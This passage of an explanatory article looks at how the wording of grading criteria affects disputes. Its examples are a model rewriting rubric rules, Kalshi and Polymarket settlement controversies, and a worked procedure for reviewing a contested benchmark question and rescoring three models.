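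The researchers also had a model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement between 12 methods of interpretation. On a scale where 0 means complete agreement and 1 means an even split, average disagreement started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell below 0.10. But one rule that had required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture now only prohibited promoting or condoning it. A cake recipe clearly meets the new rule but arguably not the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. Even so, maintainers who reword a criterion should test both versions on the same answers, since a change in the standard could also increase agreement.

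### A dispute over a forecasting question

Prediction markets also depend on written criteria, and people lose money when the wording is unclear. On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The law firm Steptoe describes a dispute over markets on who would perform at the Super Bowl half-time show in February 2026. Trading on the question exceeded $47 million on Kalshi and $10 million on Polymarket. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the background, dancing and mouthing the lyrics without a microphone.

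Under Kalshi's rules, dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument was not a performance. This settled how to treat a background dancer, but not whether mouthing the words counted as singing or what evidence would decide the matter. Kalshi's spokeswoman said it was unclear whether Cardi B was singing, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Cardi B's cameo in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show*.

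Kalshi had a rule that let it settle ambiguous cases at its own discretion. It paid the last prices before it paused trading, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no". A trader who had paid 90 cents for "no" therefore lost 16 cents, but would have earned 10 if Kalshi had settled on "no". One trader who had bet on "yes" complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700. Polymarket, which had its own rules, decided that Cardi B had performed, and Fortune (2026) reported that this decision was also in dispute.

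Kalshi had fixed its procedure in advance, but the procedure gave the company so much discretion that the losing side had reason to object. Steptoe recommends limiting that discretion, naming the evidence that will count, and testing the wording on borderline cases before trading starts. A benchmark could use a narrower rule, such as accepting every answer that is correct under a reasonable reading of the question.

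Clear wording doesn't help people who haven't read it. Later that month, Kalshi halted a market on whether Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office, after reports of his death. Breen explains in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that under the published rules, a death had always meant settling the contract at the last price before it. Many traders still expected "yes" to pay in full. Kalshi reimbursed their net losses and then added a general rule about deaths. It filed the rule on 2 March, and the rule took effect on 17 March, according to PredictionDesk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*, so traders had two weeks' notice.

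### One disputed item, from complaint to new score

Suppose a medical benchmark has 400 questions and the maintainers have published scores for three models under version 1.0. Before testing, they published a dated hash of the answer key and a procedure for handling complaints. Question 212 asks for a drug's main side effect, and the key accepts only "nausea". The developer of model B complains that its model deserved the point for answering "headache".

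1. **Complaint.** The maintainers log the complaint, its date and the developer's interest in the result. The published scores stay the same for now.
2. **Blind review.** A staff member gives three outside doctors the question, the drug's prescribing information and the two answers in random order. The doctors don't know which answer is in the key, which models gave it or who complained.
3. **Decision.** The doctors find that nausea is more common but headache more often makes patients stop taking the drug. The author's notes don't say which kind of "main" the question meant, so this is a clarification. The procedure requires the maintainers to accept both answers in the current version.
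4. **Similar items.** The maintainers search for every other question containing "main" or "most important", whether or not models got it wrong. The doctors find the same ambiguity in question 37.
5. **Random audit.** Other reviewers check 50 passes and 50 failures, drawn at random from all three models, with the names hidden. One of the passes is undeserved, because the key to question 118 gives an incorrect maximum dose. The maintainers correct the key for every model.
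6. **Judge check.** The judge regrades 200 fixed answers, and its verdicts differ from the original ones no more often than they did between two runs at the start.
7. **Rescoring.** The maintainers regrade the saved answers of all three models under the new key.

The changes have these effects:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 281 (70.25%) | 280 (70%) | 250 (62.5%) |
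| Question 212: accept "headache" too | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Question 37: accept a second answer | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Question 118: correct the dose | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Version 1.1 | 283 (70.75%) | 280 (70%) | 251 (62.75%) |

If the maintainers had changed only question 212, model B would have tied with model A. The full procedure left model B's score unchanged, although its developer was right about the question, and increased model A's lead to three answers. That lead is still far too small to show that model A is better, since each score has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

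The maintainers publish both sets of scores, the reasons for each change, a dated hash of the new key and the audit's error rate. One undeserved pass in a sample of 50 suggests about 16 among the 811 passes in version 1.0. With such a small sample, though, the true number could be as low as the two they found or higher than 80. The maintainers can either pay for a larger audit or tell readers about the uncertainty.

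For version 2.0, the maintainers reword question 212 to ask for the drug's most common side effect, and the key again accepts only "nausea". The saved answers were to the old question, so models A, B and C must answer the new one before they can receive a version 2.0 score.
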